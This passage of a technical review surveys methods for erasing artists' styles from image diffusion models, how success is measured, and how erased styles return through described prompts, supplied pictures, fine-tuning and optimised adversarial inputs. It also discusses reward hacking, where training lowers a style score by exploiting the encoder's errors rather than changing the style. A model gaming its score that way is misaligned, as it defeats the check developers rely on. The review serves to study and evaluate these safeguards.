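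Suppose the score is the true resemblance plus an error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If a developer selects pictures that score 2 points below average, their true resemblance to the illustrator's work will be only 1 point below average, on average. The other point is error. With training, even less of the drop in score can be real, because training changes the pictures in whatever way lowers the score fastest, and exploiting the encoder's errors may be easier than changing the style.

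Frochte's results suggest one way this could happen. The CSD encoder rated two works by the same artist as less similar if they used different techniques. A model might therefore lower its score by giving the fox the grain of an etching while keeping the violet outlines and the city clothes. If the illustrator's published pictures all have a grey cast from her scanner, the model might learn only to leave out the cast.

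In reward hacking, a model gets a good score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, describe a similar failure in Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which trains an image model on preferences. They argue that DUO rewards the model for removing noise less accurately when the prompt contains the unwanted concept, which can spoil the picture without removing the concept. They are criticising a rival method, and DUO did well in their tests on nudity. But this failure would be a serious problem for style, since a blurry fox can still be recognisably the illustrator's. It will matter more if developers follow *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which treats erasure as the optimisation of a reward.

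A developer can reduce the risk by testing the model with a different encoder from the one used in training. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution for objects in *Semantic Surgery*. Their system uses one detector to find objects it has failed to remove, so they measured the final results with another. This precaution is weaker for style, because different encoders can make the same mistakes. Frochte found that three encoders trained without style tags also confused Levitan with Shishkin, so the developer would still need editors to look at the fox images.

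### Reversing the effect of a name

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method by Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the artist's name from the developer and uses no style score or pictures by the artist. The training signal comes from comparing what the model does with the name and without it.

The derivation has five steps. An asterisk marks the original model, which stays fixed.

1. Let P*(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and P*(c|x) the probability that x goes with the name c. The new model should make a picture rarer the more strongly it goes with the name:

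   P(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c|x)^η

   The number η sets the strength of the erasure.

2. By Bayes' theorem, P*(c|x) = P*(x|c) P*(c) / P*(x).

3. Substitute this into the first formula, take logarithms, and find the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest. The term P*(c) drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture:

   ∇log P(x) = ∇log P*(x) − η[∇log P*(x|c) − ∇log P*(x)]

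4. A diffusion model's noise prediction points in the opposite direction to this gradient, apart from a scaling factor, because removing noise makes a picture more probable. Noise predictions can therefore replace the gradients:

   ε_target = ε*(xₜ, t) − η[ε*(xₜ, c, t) − ε*(xₜ, t)]

5. Fine-tuning then minimises the difference between this target and the new model's prediction when it receives the name:

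   L = ‖ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε_target‖²

Suppose at one point in a noisy picture, the original model predicts 0.50 without a prompt and 0.70 with the illustrator's name. The name adds 0.20, so with η = 1, the new model learns to predict 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 when it receives the name.

The effect on finished pictures is stronger than this, because image generators normally exaggerate the influence of a prompt. They take the prediction without the prompt and add the prompt's contribution multiplied by a factor. With a factor of 3, the original model would use 0.50 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.10. If the prediction without a prompt hasn't changed, the edited model would use 0.50 − 3 × 0.20 = −0.10. Raising the factor, which used to make a picture more like the illustrator's, now makes it less like them.

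In each training step, the model being edited produces a partly finished picture from the name. The frozen original then makes its two predictions, and the program adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues used only 1,000 steps.

This method doesn't require reference works, so there is no risk of including forgeries. But it defines the illustrator's style as whatever her name changes in the model's predictions. If her name is Rose Field, the name may mostly add flowers, and the model will learn to avoid flowers. If the model has never connected her name with anything, its predictions are the same with and without the name, and training has almost nothing to remove. The model may still draw foxes like hers when someone asks for violet outlines.

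Developers using ESD must also choose which weights to change. The words of the prompt affect the picture through the network's cross-attention layers. ESD-x changes only these layers, while ESD-u changes the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost aspects of his style. With ESD-x, the effect was mostly limited to prompts that named him. They therefore recommended ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which a developer may want to remove even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

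The recommendation makes sense if the aim is to spare other artists' styles, but it also determines which reading of the norm the model learns. ESD-x mostly enforces the name reading, while ESD-u is closer to the attribution reading but does more damage to other styles.

### What should the model draw instead?

ESD specifies what the model should move away from, but not what it should draw. Other methods map the name to a substitute. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, write the general form as

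L = ‖ε(e) − ε*(a)‖² + ‖ε(p) − ε*(p)‖²

where e is the prompt to erase, a is the substitute (often called the anchor), and p is a prompt whose results should stay the same. For the illustrator, e might be "a fox in the style of Rose Field" and a might be "a fox". The second term gives the developer a way to protect other artists, which the basic ESD loss lacks.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of substitute affects other concepts. They used 25 kinds of object in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and generated 500 pictures of each kind. When they erased "English springer", a dog breed, the model also became much worse at drawing similar dogs, but it could still draw most unrelated objects.

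Bui and colleagues then compared several kinds of substitute. A synonym did the least damage but erased the least. An empty prompt worked about as well as an unrelated object. A close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as another breed ("Clumber spaniel"), gave the best results for other concepts. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a relative automatically.

This advice is awkward to apply to artists, because the closest match for one illustrator is probably another illustrator. A developer who followed it literally might train the model to answer requests for Rose Field's style by imitating her colleague's. That would preserve the model's abilities well, but it would violate the norm by copying a different artist. The developer would have to exclude living artists from the search, and perhaps settle for "contemporary picture-book illustration".

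Whichever object Bui and colleagues erased, the model got worse at drawing bell cotes and oboes. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for most of the other objects. If styles behave the same way, erasing one artist's style on request is most likely to degrade the model's imitation of other artists whom it imitates only moderately well.

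Bui and colleagues tested AGE on the styles of five artists, erasing one style at a time and trying to keep the other four. They measured how well pictures matched their prompts. By that measure, AGE preserved the other styles slightly better than an earlier method but erased the chosen style slightly less.

There may be no correct substitute. Chatthee and colleagues call the choice "inherently subjective" and leave it to the user, since a model could reasonably replace Barack Obama with a person, an African American or a U.S. president. Their method trains the name's internal representation to become less similar to the original, but limits this change by penalising the model if the name keeps less than 40 per cent of its original similarity to the substitute.

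### Removing many artists in one calculation

Some methods skip gradual training. A cross-attention layer multiplies the text embedding by a table of weights, W, so a developer can look for a new table W′ that sends each erased name where its substitute used to go and leaves the protected prompts where they were:

minimise Σₑ ‖W′e − Wa‖² + Σₚ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

Here e, a and p are embeddings of the erased names, their substitutes and the protected prompts. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution if the protected prompts are varied enough:

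W′ = W(Σ aeᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)(Σ eeᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is a well-known method of this kind. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Adding a hundred artists to the sums still leaves only one equation to solve for each table.

The solution also shows why the edit makes the model worse at similar artists' styles. In the simplest case, the developer erases one name, all embeddings have length 1, and the protected prompts don't favour any direction. If a colleague's embedding then has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the illustrator's, the edit changes the colleague's result by 80 per cent as much as hers. The developer can reduce the change to the colleague's result by putting the colleague on the protected list, but no list will include every similar artist.

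### The style is still a name

None of these methods uses a description of the illustrator's pictures. ESD starts from her name, substitution needs a name and a replacement, and UCE needs a list of names and replacements.

Results for objects suggest that such a specification can be narrow. Xiong and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. After erasure with ESD-x, the object still appeared in 22.2 per cent of pictures from simple prompts that named it, and in 63.2 per cent of pictures from prompts that ChatGPT had paraphrased, such as one about a "sleek jetliner" instead of an airplane.

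Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CE-SDWV*, also criticise methods that tie a concept to particular words. They have a language model write a vocabulary for the concept and sentences that use it, find the main patterns in the sentences' embeddings, and suppress those patterns in every prompt. For the fox illustrator, the vocabulary might include "gouache", "violet outlines" and "animals in coats", so the developer is again relying on a list of traits, now chosen by a language model. This could suppress her style even when a user leaves out her name, but it could also spoil gouache images for people who have never heard of her.

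Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, take more care to spare other concepts. Their program breaks the embedding of a name into a list of simpler features, then removes any that a set of ordinary concepts also activates. This might solve the problem with Rose Field, provided "rose" is among the ordinary concepts. But if her style consists of ordinary features in an unusual combination, as Sibley's account of words like "delicate" suggests, little may be left on the list except her name.

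Editing the weights makes Request F harder to accommodate. A developer can add an exception to a written rule for artists who prove their identity, but an edited model responds the same way to everyone who types the artist's name. To give the illustrator the background for her next book, the developer would have to keep an unedited copy of the model.

### Erasing 100 artists and keeping 100

Xiong and colleagues compared several erasure methods on 200 artists. They erased 100 and tried to keep the rest, using the prompt "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name. Their main measure was the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture, multiplied by 100. They also generated pictures from 30,000 ordinary photo captions and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real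 ones.

| Method | CLIP, erased artists (lower is better) | CLIP, kept artists (higher is better) | CLIP, ordinary captions (higher is better) | FID, ordinary captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.63 | 28.90 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| AC | 29.26 | 28.54 | 31.29 | 14.08 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 29.52 | 15.19 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | 27.76 | 17.07 |
| UCE | 21.35 | 26.32 | 19.17 | 77.72 |
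| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 29.51 | 12.71 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 31.34 | 14.04 |

AC maps each artist to a more generic concept, and here it barely erased any artist's style. ESD-x lowered the score by 8.74 points for the erased artists and by 7.69 points for the artists it was supposed to leave alone. ESD-u lowered the two scores by 9.97 and 9.35 points. ESD looked much more precise when Gandikota and colleagues erased single artists, so the damage to other artists' styles probably accumulates with each artist erased.

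UCE did less harm to the artists' styles that were meant to be kept, but it ruined the model for everything else. MACE, which trains a small module for each erased concept and then combines the modules, avoided most of this damage. Xiong and colleagues took the results for MACE and the other common baselines from the original MACE paper, so those results come from researchers with an interest in the comparison.

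Semantic Surgery, Xiong and colleagues' own method, performs best, with almost no damage to the kept artists. It estimates from the prompt's embedding whether an erased artist is present and, if so, subtracts that artist's direction from the embedding, without changing the model's weights. Otherwise it leaves the prompt alone, which probably explains why its results on ordinary captions are identical to the original model's. It is in effect a sophisticated name rule, and like a filter it offers little protection once users have the weights, because they can run the model without it.

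An average over 100 artists can also hide serious damage to the few styles that most resemble an erased one. Chatthee and colleagues consider such damage to close neighbours a generally unsolved problem. They erased Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Jackson Pollock from Stable Diffusion and measured how much its pictures in 50 other styles changed. Their method gave the best balance between erasing the target and preserving the other styles.

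They also tried erasing one person, one artist and one cartoon character from FLUX, a newer model. After ESD, a classifier no longer detected the targets, but ESD changed other concepts about six times as much as their own method did (1,512 against 240, on a scale where 0 means no change). UCE changed other concepts much less (268), but the classifier still detected the targets in 33 per cent of pictures.

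### Why not edit only part of the picture?

Gandikota and colleagues show that, in a picture of a car, the cross-attention layers respond to the word "car" in particular places. A program could use a map of those places to change or remove the car without changing the street.

A style isn't confined to one part of a picture. The illustrator's outlines run around the fox, the tram stop and the puddles, and her colours and spacing extend across the whole page. If a program edits only the fox, the tram stop will still look like hers. Selecting everything that shows her style would mean selecting the entire picture.

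Detecting a style poses a related difficulty. Semantic Surgery can check a finished picture with a detector and repeat the edit if the concept is still there. Xiong and colleagues used this step for objects and explicit content, but not for styles. Bui and colleagues say that no reliable detector of artistic styles exists. A style score could replace the detector, but the developer would then have to deal with the score's errors.

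### Twenty prompts instead of one

Pham and colleagues think much of the collateral damage comes from training on a bare name. A picture generated from "Barack Obama" alone may also include a suit and an American flag, and the loss doesn't distinguish these from the person to be removed. They therefore trained on 20 varied prompts for each concept. In their main version, each prompt is paired with one that differs only in the concept, so "Henry Cavill waving" might be paired with "a man waving". Keeping the waving in both prompts encourages the model to change only the person.

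Adding varied prompts without matching partners can make a model worse at preserving the objects it should keep. In a test that erased five objects at once, plain ESD preserved other objects in 47 per cent of pictures. This fell to 35 per cent with varied prompts alone and rose to 73 per cent when the prompts had matching partners.

For style, Pham and colleagues erased Kelly McKernan's style and checked the effect on the styles of 24 other artists. Their training prompts varied the subject, for example by asking for a bushy-tailed fox in McKernan's style. For UCE, they instead blended the embedding of McKernan's name with those of phrases such as "a painting". The table compares training on the name alone with varied training for five methods. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a low value for the other artists means that the edited model still reproduces their styles much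 as the original did.

| Method | CLIP, McKernan: name alone | CLIP, McKernan: varied | LPIPS, other artists: name alone | LPIPS, other artists: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33.04 | 32.89 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ESD | 30.33 | 31.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| AP | 30.11 | 29.68 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| AGE | 30.26 | 31.10 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ACE | 30.67 | 33.29 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Varied training better preserved the other artists' styles in every case, but the improvements were mostly small. It didn't clearly improve the erasure of McKernan's style: her CLIP score rose for three of the five methods, and the increase for ACE was large enough to suggest that more of her style survived. The technique worked better on people's faces. When Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities with ESD, an AI judge's rating of the pictures' resemblance to them fell from 11.78 to 5.50 per cent.

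Pham and colleagues suggest that the invented prompts may be part of the reason. They say McKernan never painted a fox with a bushy tail, so the model's attempt at one may show little of her style, leaving little for training to remove. If they are right, a developer should base the prompts on what the artist actually paints. Someone would then have to study the artist's work, which erasing by name was supposed to make unnecessary.

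### What does a low score prove?

Most of these tests count an erasure as successful if the CLIP score falls. Bui and colleagues chose this measure because they had no reliable style detector and considered human evaluation expensive and easily biased. But the score is only CLIP's estimate of how well the picture matches the prompt, and it can fall for several reasons.

Suppose the prompt is "a fox at a tram stop in the style of Rose Field". One edited model draws the fox in plain pencil, and another draws a bicycle in flat gouache with violet outlines. Only the first model has erased the style, but its fox might score 27 and the bicycle 22, because the prompt is mostly about a fox. Pham and colleagues warn that the measure can misrank results in this way.

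A model can also get a low score by following every prompt poorly. After UCE had erased 100 artists, the model's pictures for ordinary captions scored only 19.17, although nobody had tried to erase what those captions described. ESD-u's score of 19.66 for the erased artists is therefore ambiguous, since pictures that have little to do with their prompts can score about the same. If CLIP has never learned the fox illustrator's name, her style may hardly affect the score.

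LPIPS has a similar weakness as a measure of erasure, where a large change counts as success. In *DuMo*'s (2025) tests, erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x changed his pictures by 0.40, compared with 0.25 for UCE. *DuMo* nevertheless calls ESD's erasure excessive, because it changed the pictures' structure as well as their style. A high LPIPS score can come from a change of subject, such as the fox turning into a bicycle, even if the violet outlines remain.

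Chatthee and colleagues instead used a classifier that assigns each image to one of 1,119 artists. It was over 99 per cent accurate on the famous painters whose styles they erased, so it tests more directly whether a style is recognisable. It would probably be less accurate for a little-known illustrator. Because it has to pick one name, an erasure may also count as successful when an imitation of Monet becomes slightly more like Sisley, even if most viewers would still attribute it to Monet.

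Gandikota and colleagues showed participants five real works by an artist and one other picture, and had them rate on a five-point scale how similar the picture was to those works. The picture could come from ESD, from a method that steers the model away from the style during generation, from the artist, or from a similar human artist (Kirbi Fagan, in McKernan's case). ESD removed the intended style better than the methods it was compared with.

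Including Fagan gives the developer a reasonable stopping point, because pictures from the edited model don't need to look less like McKernan's than another artist's honest work does. But the generated pictures came from prompts that named an artist, so the study didn't test what happens when a user describes McKernan's style without naming her. A test of the attribution reading would also need prompts that list her traits, and raters who see the results beside both her pictures and Fagan's.

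## Does an erased style stay erased?

Suppose a developer has erased Rose Field's style, and the model now draws a plain pencil fox when a prompt names her. It may have lost the ability to draw like her, or it may only have stopped doing so when her name appears. The developer can't distinguish these cases by testing only with prompts that name her. The difference matters if a user describes her violet outlines, uploads one of her pictures or trains the model further.

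*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure could work. Training may make the model respond to prompts for the concept with something else, while the ability to produce it stays in the weights. Or training may remove the ability by making pictures of the concept improbable whatever the input, in which case the prompt should produce the nearest thing the model can still draw. A sensible replacement picture doesn't prove removal, because diffusion models also draw sensible pictures when the prompt is a random string of letters.

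They compared seven methods on ten objects and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). The methods were UCE, the two versions of ESD, gradient ascent, task vectors, RECE and STEREO. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a model to produce the concept more often, then subtracts that change from the weights. RECE and STEREO look for inputs that still produce the concept and erase those as well.

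On most tests, UCE and ESD behaved like steering, while gradient ascent behaved like removal. Task vectors and STEREO looked like removal on some tests but not on others, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several tests. They also found that as the erasure got stronger, models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors often settled on one substitute for the concept, as expected from removal, while models erased with ESD drew a variety of things.

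The percentages in this study cover only the objects. For the styles, Lu and colleagues relied on example pictures and CLIP scores, which have the weaknesses Pham and colleagues describe.

### Describing the style without naming it

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested 40 art styles with prompts that describe a style without naming it. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each style. A long description of Van Gogh's style mentions Arles, cypress trees and "impasto brushwork". Each model generated 30 pictures per prompt, and a classifier trained on 129 styles checked them. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier found the erased style. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022.

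| Prompt | Original model | AC | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 67.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Short description | 18.6 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Long description | 10.9 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Descriptions rarely produced the style even in the original model, which partly explains the low figures in the last two rows. It is fairer to compare each figure with the original model's. By that measure, ESD, UCE and MACE removed 93 to 97 per cent of the style's appearances when the prompt named the style, but only 37 to 65 per cent when the prompt described it.

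This audit is the best evidence that erasing a name leaves much of the look behind, and it covers far more styles than the others. The problem would probably be larger in a newer model that follows descriptions more closely, because even before erasure that model would draw the style from a description more often. However, the classifier may have counted some pictures as matches because of their cypress trees rather than their style, and ChatGPT can describe a famous style more fully than most users could describe Rose Field's.

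### Starting from a picture

Lu and colleagues also had the erased models fill in a square missing from the middle of a picture. The task-vector model had held up well against optimised prompts, but it still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. The models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO produced little that was meaningful.

It isn't clear how much this test proves about style. The missing square was only about a fifth of the picture, and the rest was full of swirling strokes. A model that had never seen a Van Gogh might continue the swirls too, just as it would continue the pattern of a brick wall. The test would need such a model for comparison.

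In another test, the original model started a picture and the erased model finished it. When the original did all 50 steps, a classifier recognised the object in 78.0 per cent of pictures. When the erased model took over after five steps, the figure was 42.7 per cent for UCE, 37.8 for ESD-x, 32.5 for ESD-u and 1.1 for gradient ascent. For STEREO, it was 3.2 per cent after five steps but 21.2 after ten. These figures are for objects, but the example pictures show Van Gogh's style returning in the UCE model after five steps.

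*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests style erasure using existing pictures and an empty prompt, so a method that only changes the model's response to words should fail. The table gives the paper's percentages for how often a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style. AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains the model against optimised inputs as well as ordinary ones. VisualErase is the paper's own method.

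| Method | Prompt asks for Van Gogh | Picture and no text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 60% |
| MACE | 4% | 72% |
| RECE | 18% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO appear to erase the style perfectly when tested with prompts alone. But when given a picture to work from, AdvUnlearn produces the style nearly as often as an unedited model. Some of that style may come from the picture rather than the weights, and the test again lacks a comparison with a model that never learned Van Gogh. The same group designed both the test and the method that passes it.

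Users can also ask a model to edit pictures they supply. *ACE* (2025) trains the model to resist adding an erased concept during both editing and ordinary generation. It reports erasing ten artists' styles, but the experiment that isolates the benefit for editing used characters rather than styles.

### Training the model on something else

People who download a model often fine-tune it for their own purposes. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that this can accidentally undo an earlier developer's erasure. They tested seven methods, and in one experiment they erased 100 celebrities, fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, and then prompted it for the erased ones by name.

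| Method | Erased celebrities recognised before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Objects erased with ESD came back almost completely (from 19.2 to 99.0 per cent), while objects erased with MACE didn't come back at all. Some models drew an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car when prompted for an airplane. UCE held up best in these experiments but did badly when Lu and colleagues gave it pictures, so a method that passes one kind of test may fail another.

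None of these experiments involved an artist's style, but a proof by Suriyakumar and colleagues may apply to styles. They show that, in a simplified linear model, an erased concept partly returns whenever fine-tuning pushes the weights even slightly in the directions that the erasure changed. If real models behave similarly, erased styles should be prone to returning, since almost any set of pictures teaches a model something about colour and line.

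*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) provides some direct evidence about style. It used DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, on models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased. In the example pictures, the style partly returned after erasure by earlier methods, and less so after erasure by SHACE, the method the paper proposes.

Deliberate retraining can bring an erased style back. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) took six models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased and retrained them on pictures in that style. After 100 training steps, a classifier found the style in at least 81.5 per cent of pictures from five of the models, including the one erased with the paper's own method. For the sixth, erased with AdvUnlearn, the figure was 27.5 per cent. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025)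 reports that concepts erased with ESD and UCE also return after light fine-tuning, and illustrates this with objects. It concludes that the edits often affect only surface behavior.

That conclusion would be safer if we knew how fast a model learns Van Gogh's style for the first time. Beginners take much longer than a week to learn a language, so a person who relearns one in a week had probably kept some of it. These results show that erasing a style from a released model won't stop anyone who has pictures in that style and wants to restore it.

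### Looking inside the model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared prompts that were identical except for the concept to find features that responded to it in the original model but responded less after erasure. They then added the original response back into the erased model and checked whether the concept returned more often than it did with randomly chosen features. The audit requires the original model, so it is mainly a tool for developers.

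The researchers applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts, including the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Georges Seurat and the German Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a statistical test supported the difference.

- Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and method.
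- Styles returned in 5 of 19, and all five were Seurat, with rates from 55 to 94 per cent.
- Van Gogh and Kirchner never exceeded 15 per cent, and Monet stayed at zero.

These counts take the better of two settings for each combination. Even the Seurat result is uncertain, because in a check of two of the five cases it depended on whether the classifier could answer "pointillism" instead.

The brushwork of the other three artists, Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, reappeared when Shi and colleagues added back the average difference across all of the activity instead of a few dozen features. Perhaps Seurat's dots correspond to a handful of features while the other styles are spread over many. But whatever Shi and colleagues add back comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the erased model may be drawing a style that the audit supplied.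 They leave open how much information remained after erasure.

### What stronger erasure costs

A program can also optimise inputs to bring an erased style back. Several newer methods therefore search for such inputs during training and erase them too, which takes more computation and can damage the rest of the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a classifier recognised unerased objects in 75.0 per cent of pictures after UCE, but in only 52.8 per cent after STEREO and 52.2 per cent after gradient ascent.

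In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this drawback. Their method, S-GRACE, alternates between finding an input that still produces the style and training the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers. Training pushes the input's representation away from the style but keeps it fairly close to where it was, so that something similar replaces the style. A language model suggests words that often accompany the style, and training also keeps their representations steady.

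The next table averages four success rates, one for ordinary prompts and one for each of three kinds of optimised prompt. The CLIP and FID scores are for ordinary captions.

| Style and method | Style returns | CLIP (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, original model | 92.0% | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 19.5% | 30.68 | 14.55 |
| Van Gogh, STEREO | 0.0% | 30.76 | 16.19 |
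| Van Gogh, S-GRACE | 0.0% | 31.22 | 13.87 |
| Picasso, original model | 87.5% | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| Picasso, ESD | 14.0% | 30.64 | 14.63 |
| Picasso, S-GRACE | 1.0% | 31.28 | 13.43 |

S-GRACE takes four minutes and barely reduces quality by these measures. But it changes only the text encoder and leaves the network that draws the picture unchanged, so in Lu and colleagues' terms it can only steer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that one kind of optimised input still defeats it.

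Xiang and colleagues argue that earlier defences, even the robust ones, are still built around prompts. They instead train the model on pairs of pictures. They took 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style and made ten realistic versions of each, with the same scene and composition. Training adds noise to the Van Gogh picture and teaches the model to predict whatever noise would, when removed, leave the realistic version:

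ε_target = (z_t − αz′) / σ

Here z_t is the noisy Van Gogh picture, z′ is the realistic version, and α and σ are the proportions of picture and noise. Suppose that at one point the Van Gogh has the value 1.0 and the realistic version 0.2, with α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and noise of 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the model learns to predict noise of (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 1.57. Removing that much noise and dividing by α gives 0.2, the value in the realistic version.

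The model learns this with both the original prompt and an empty one. Another term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures unchanged, and without it FID rises from 14.7 to 22.0. The finished model's FID is close to the original's 14.0, and training takes about 14 minutes on one processor, compared with 30 for STEREO. Van Gogh's style didn't return in any of seven tests, six of which used optimised text.

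These quality scores come from ordinary photo captions, so they wouldn't show whether the model has become worse at imitating Monet. That is worth checking because every pair trains the model to turn a painting into something realistic, which might also affect how it imitates other painters. The perfect scores are also based on only about 50 cases per test. A method that still produced the erased style 6 per cent of the time would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

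A model can even get a perfect score by drawing nothing recognisable. In an experiment on nudity, when Yin and colleagues switched off either of the terms that protect the rest of the model, optimised prompts never succeeded, but FID rose to about 90.

### Wrong target or weak enforcement?

All this might mean that developers have been erasing a style's name instead of its look. But a style can also return because training toward the right target didn't go far enough. More training would help in the second case but do little in the first. We can partly separate the two by checking whether the style still comes back in a model that has fully met its target.

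STEREO comes close to being such a model. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Van Gogh's style never returned in response to ordinary prompts and returned in at most 4 per cent of cases with optimised text, but it returned in 46 per cent of cases when the test used pictures. Training against more prompts probably wouldn't fix that, so the target seems to have been wrong.

An experiment on VisualErase itself supports this more directly. The researchers trained one version only with the original prompts and another only with empty prompts. Both used the same pairs of pictures and adjusted the same weights, so they differed only in whether training tied the change to a text. In the picture test, the style returned in 66 per cent of cases for the first version and 2 per cent for the second.

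However, a companion experiment supports weak enforcement as the explanation for the style's return. With the full VisualErase target in both runs, the return rate was 46 per cent when training adjusted only some of the cross-attention weights and zero when it adjusted all the attention weights.

The celebrity results in Suriyakumar and colleagues' study also suggest weak enforcement. The test prompts used the erased people's names, which the erasure had covered, but fine-tuning still brought their likenesses back. It isn't clear that a better definition of the concept would have helped. Van Gogh's style partly returned after DreamBooth fine-tuning, perhaps for the same reason, but most of the measurements are of faces and objects.

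*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the problem to the target, though in a narrower sense. They found that erasing "nudity" with ESD also changed the model's response to "naked" but hardly affected "sexual", "erotic" or "impure". When they moved the target closer to the middle of this group, the success rate of optimised prompts against ESD fell from 76 to 26 per cent. Their full method also reduced successful attacks on an erased Van Gogh style by about 24 per cent.

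This remedy still searches for the concept among related words. That makes sense for nudity, which has many synonyms, but proper names have so few that Wei and colleagues left synonyms out of their tests of art styles. The closest thing to a synonym for "Rose Field" is a description of her pictures.

For style, the evidence leans towards a wrong target, but apart from Wei and colleagues' 40 styles, nearly all of it concerns Van Gogh. The conclusion also depends on how the norm is read, because a fox generated from a list of traits is a failure on the attribution reading but not on the name reading.

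Even on the attribution reading, the right target may be unclear, and more thorough training can't settle what it should be. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch, and whether erasing Munch's should remove Van Gogh's.

### Is there anything separate to remove?

Rose Field's style may consist entirely of features the model has to keep. Other illustrators use flat gouache, thin outlines and animals in coats, and a model that can draw these and combine them on request can probably draw a fox like hers. Removing her style completely would then require making the model worse at gouache, outlines or combining features.

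Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, looked for signs of this in the weights. They put the cross-attention components of erased models into the original model one at a time and measured how much of the erasure each one produced. They tested more than 70 artists' styles, more than 70 objects and more than 70 celebrities. On average, the most important of the 16 components accounted for 21 per cent of the effect for styles, 26 per cent for objects and 72 per cent for celebrities.

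They also measured the damage to 24 other concepts, a third of them close to the erased one, a third further away and a third remote. For styles, 34.5 per cent of the damage fell on the close concepts and 32.5 per cent on the remote ones, an almost even spread. For objects, the figures were 39.4 and 29.4 per cent. A developer who protects only the styles closest to the erased one will therefore miss much of the damage.

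These results fit Shi and colleagues' finding that Van Gogh's brushwork returned when they restored a broad pattern of activity but not when they restored a few features. But the gap between styles and objects is small in Zhang and colleagues' data, where celebrities are the exception. If spread alone made a style impossible to remove, an object such as a dog would be nearly as hard to remove.

Style may be less scattered than Zhang and colleagues suggest. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) presents a model without Van Gogh's style that can still produce images in the styles of other artists, including Matisse, and separately tests whether such a model can still draw stars. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced the refinement of colour and style in one image model largely to a single block of the network.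 However, a block that handles style in general presumably also handles the permitted styles.

No method has yet passed every kind of test while leaving similar styles intact. In Wei and colleagues' study, MACE did the least harm to similar styles. The classifier still found them in 58.1 per cent of pictures after MACE, compared with 68.7 per cent for the original model and 20.0 per cent after ESD. But when the prompt described the erased style, more of it came through with MACE than with ESD. AC did worse than MACE on both measures. Van Gogh may also be an easy case because his style is so distinctive. The style of an illustrator who shares her materials and subjects with hundreds of colleagues may be harder to erase without affecting theirs.

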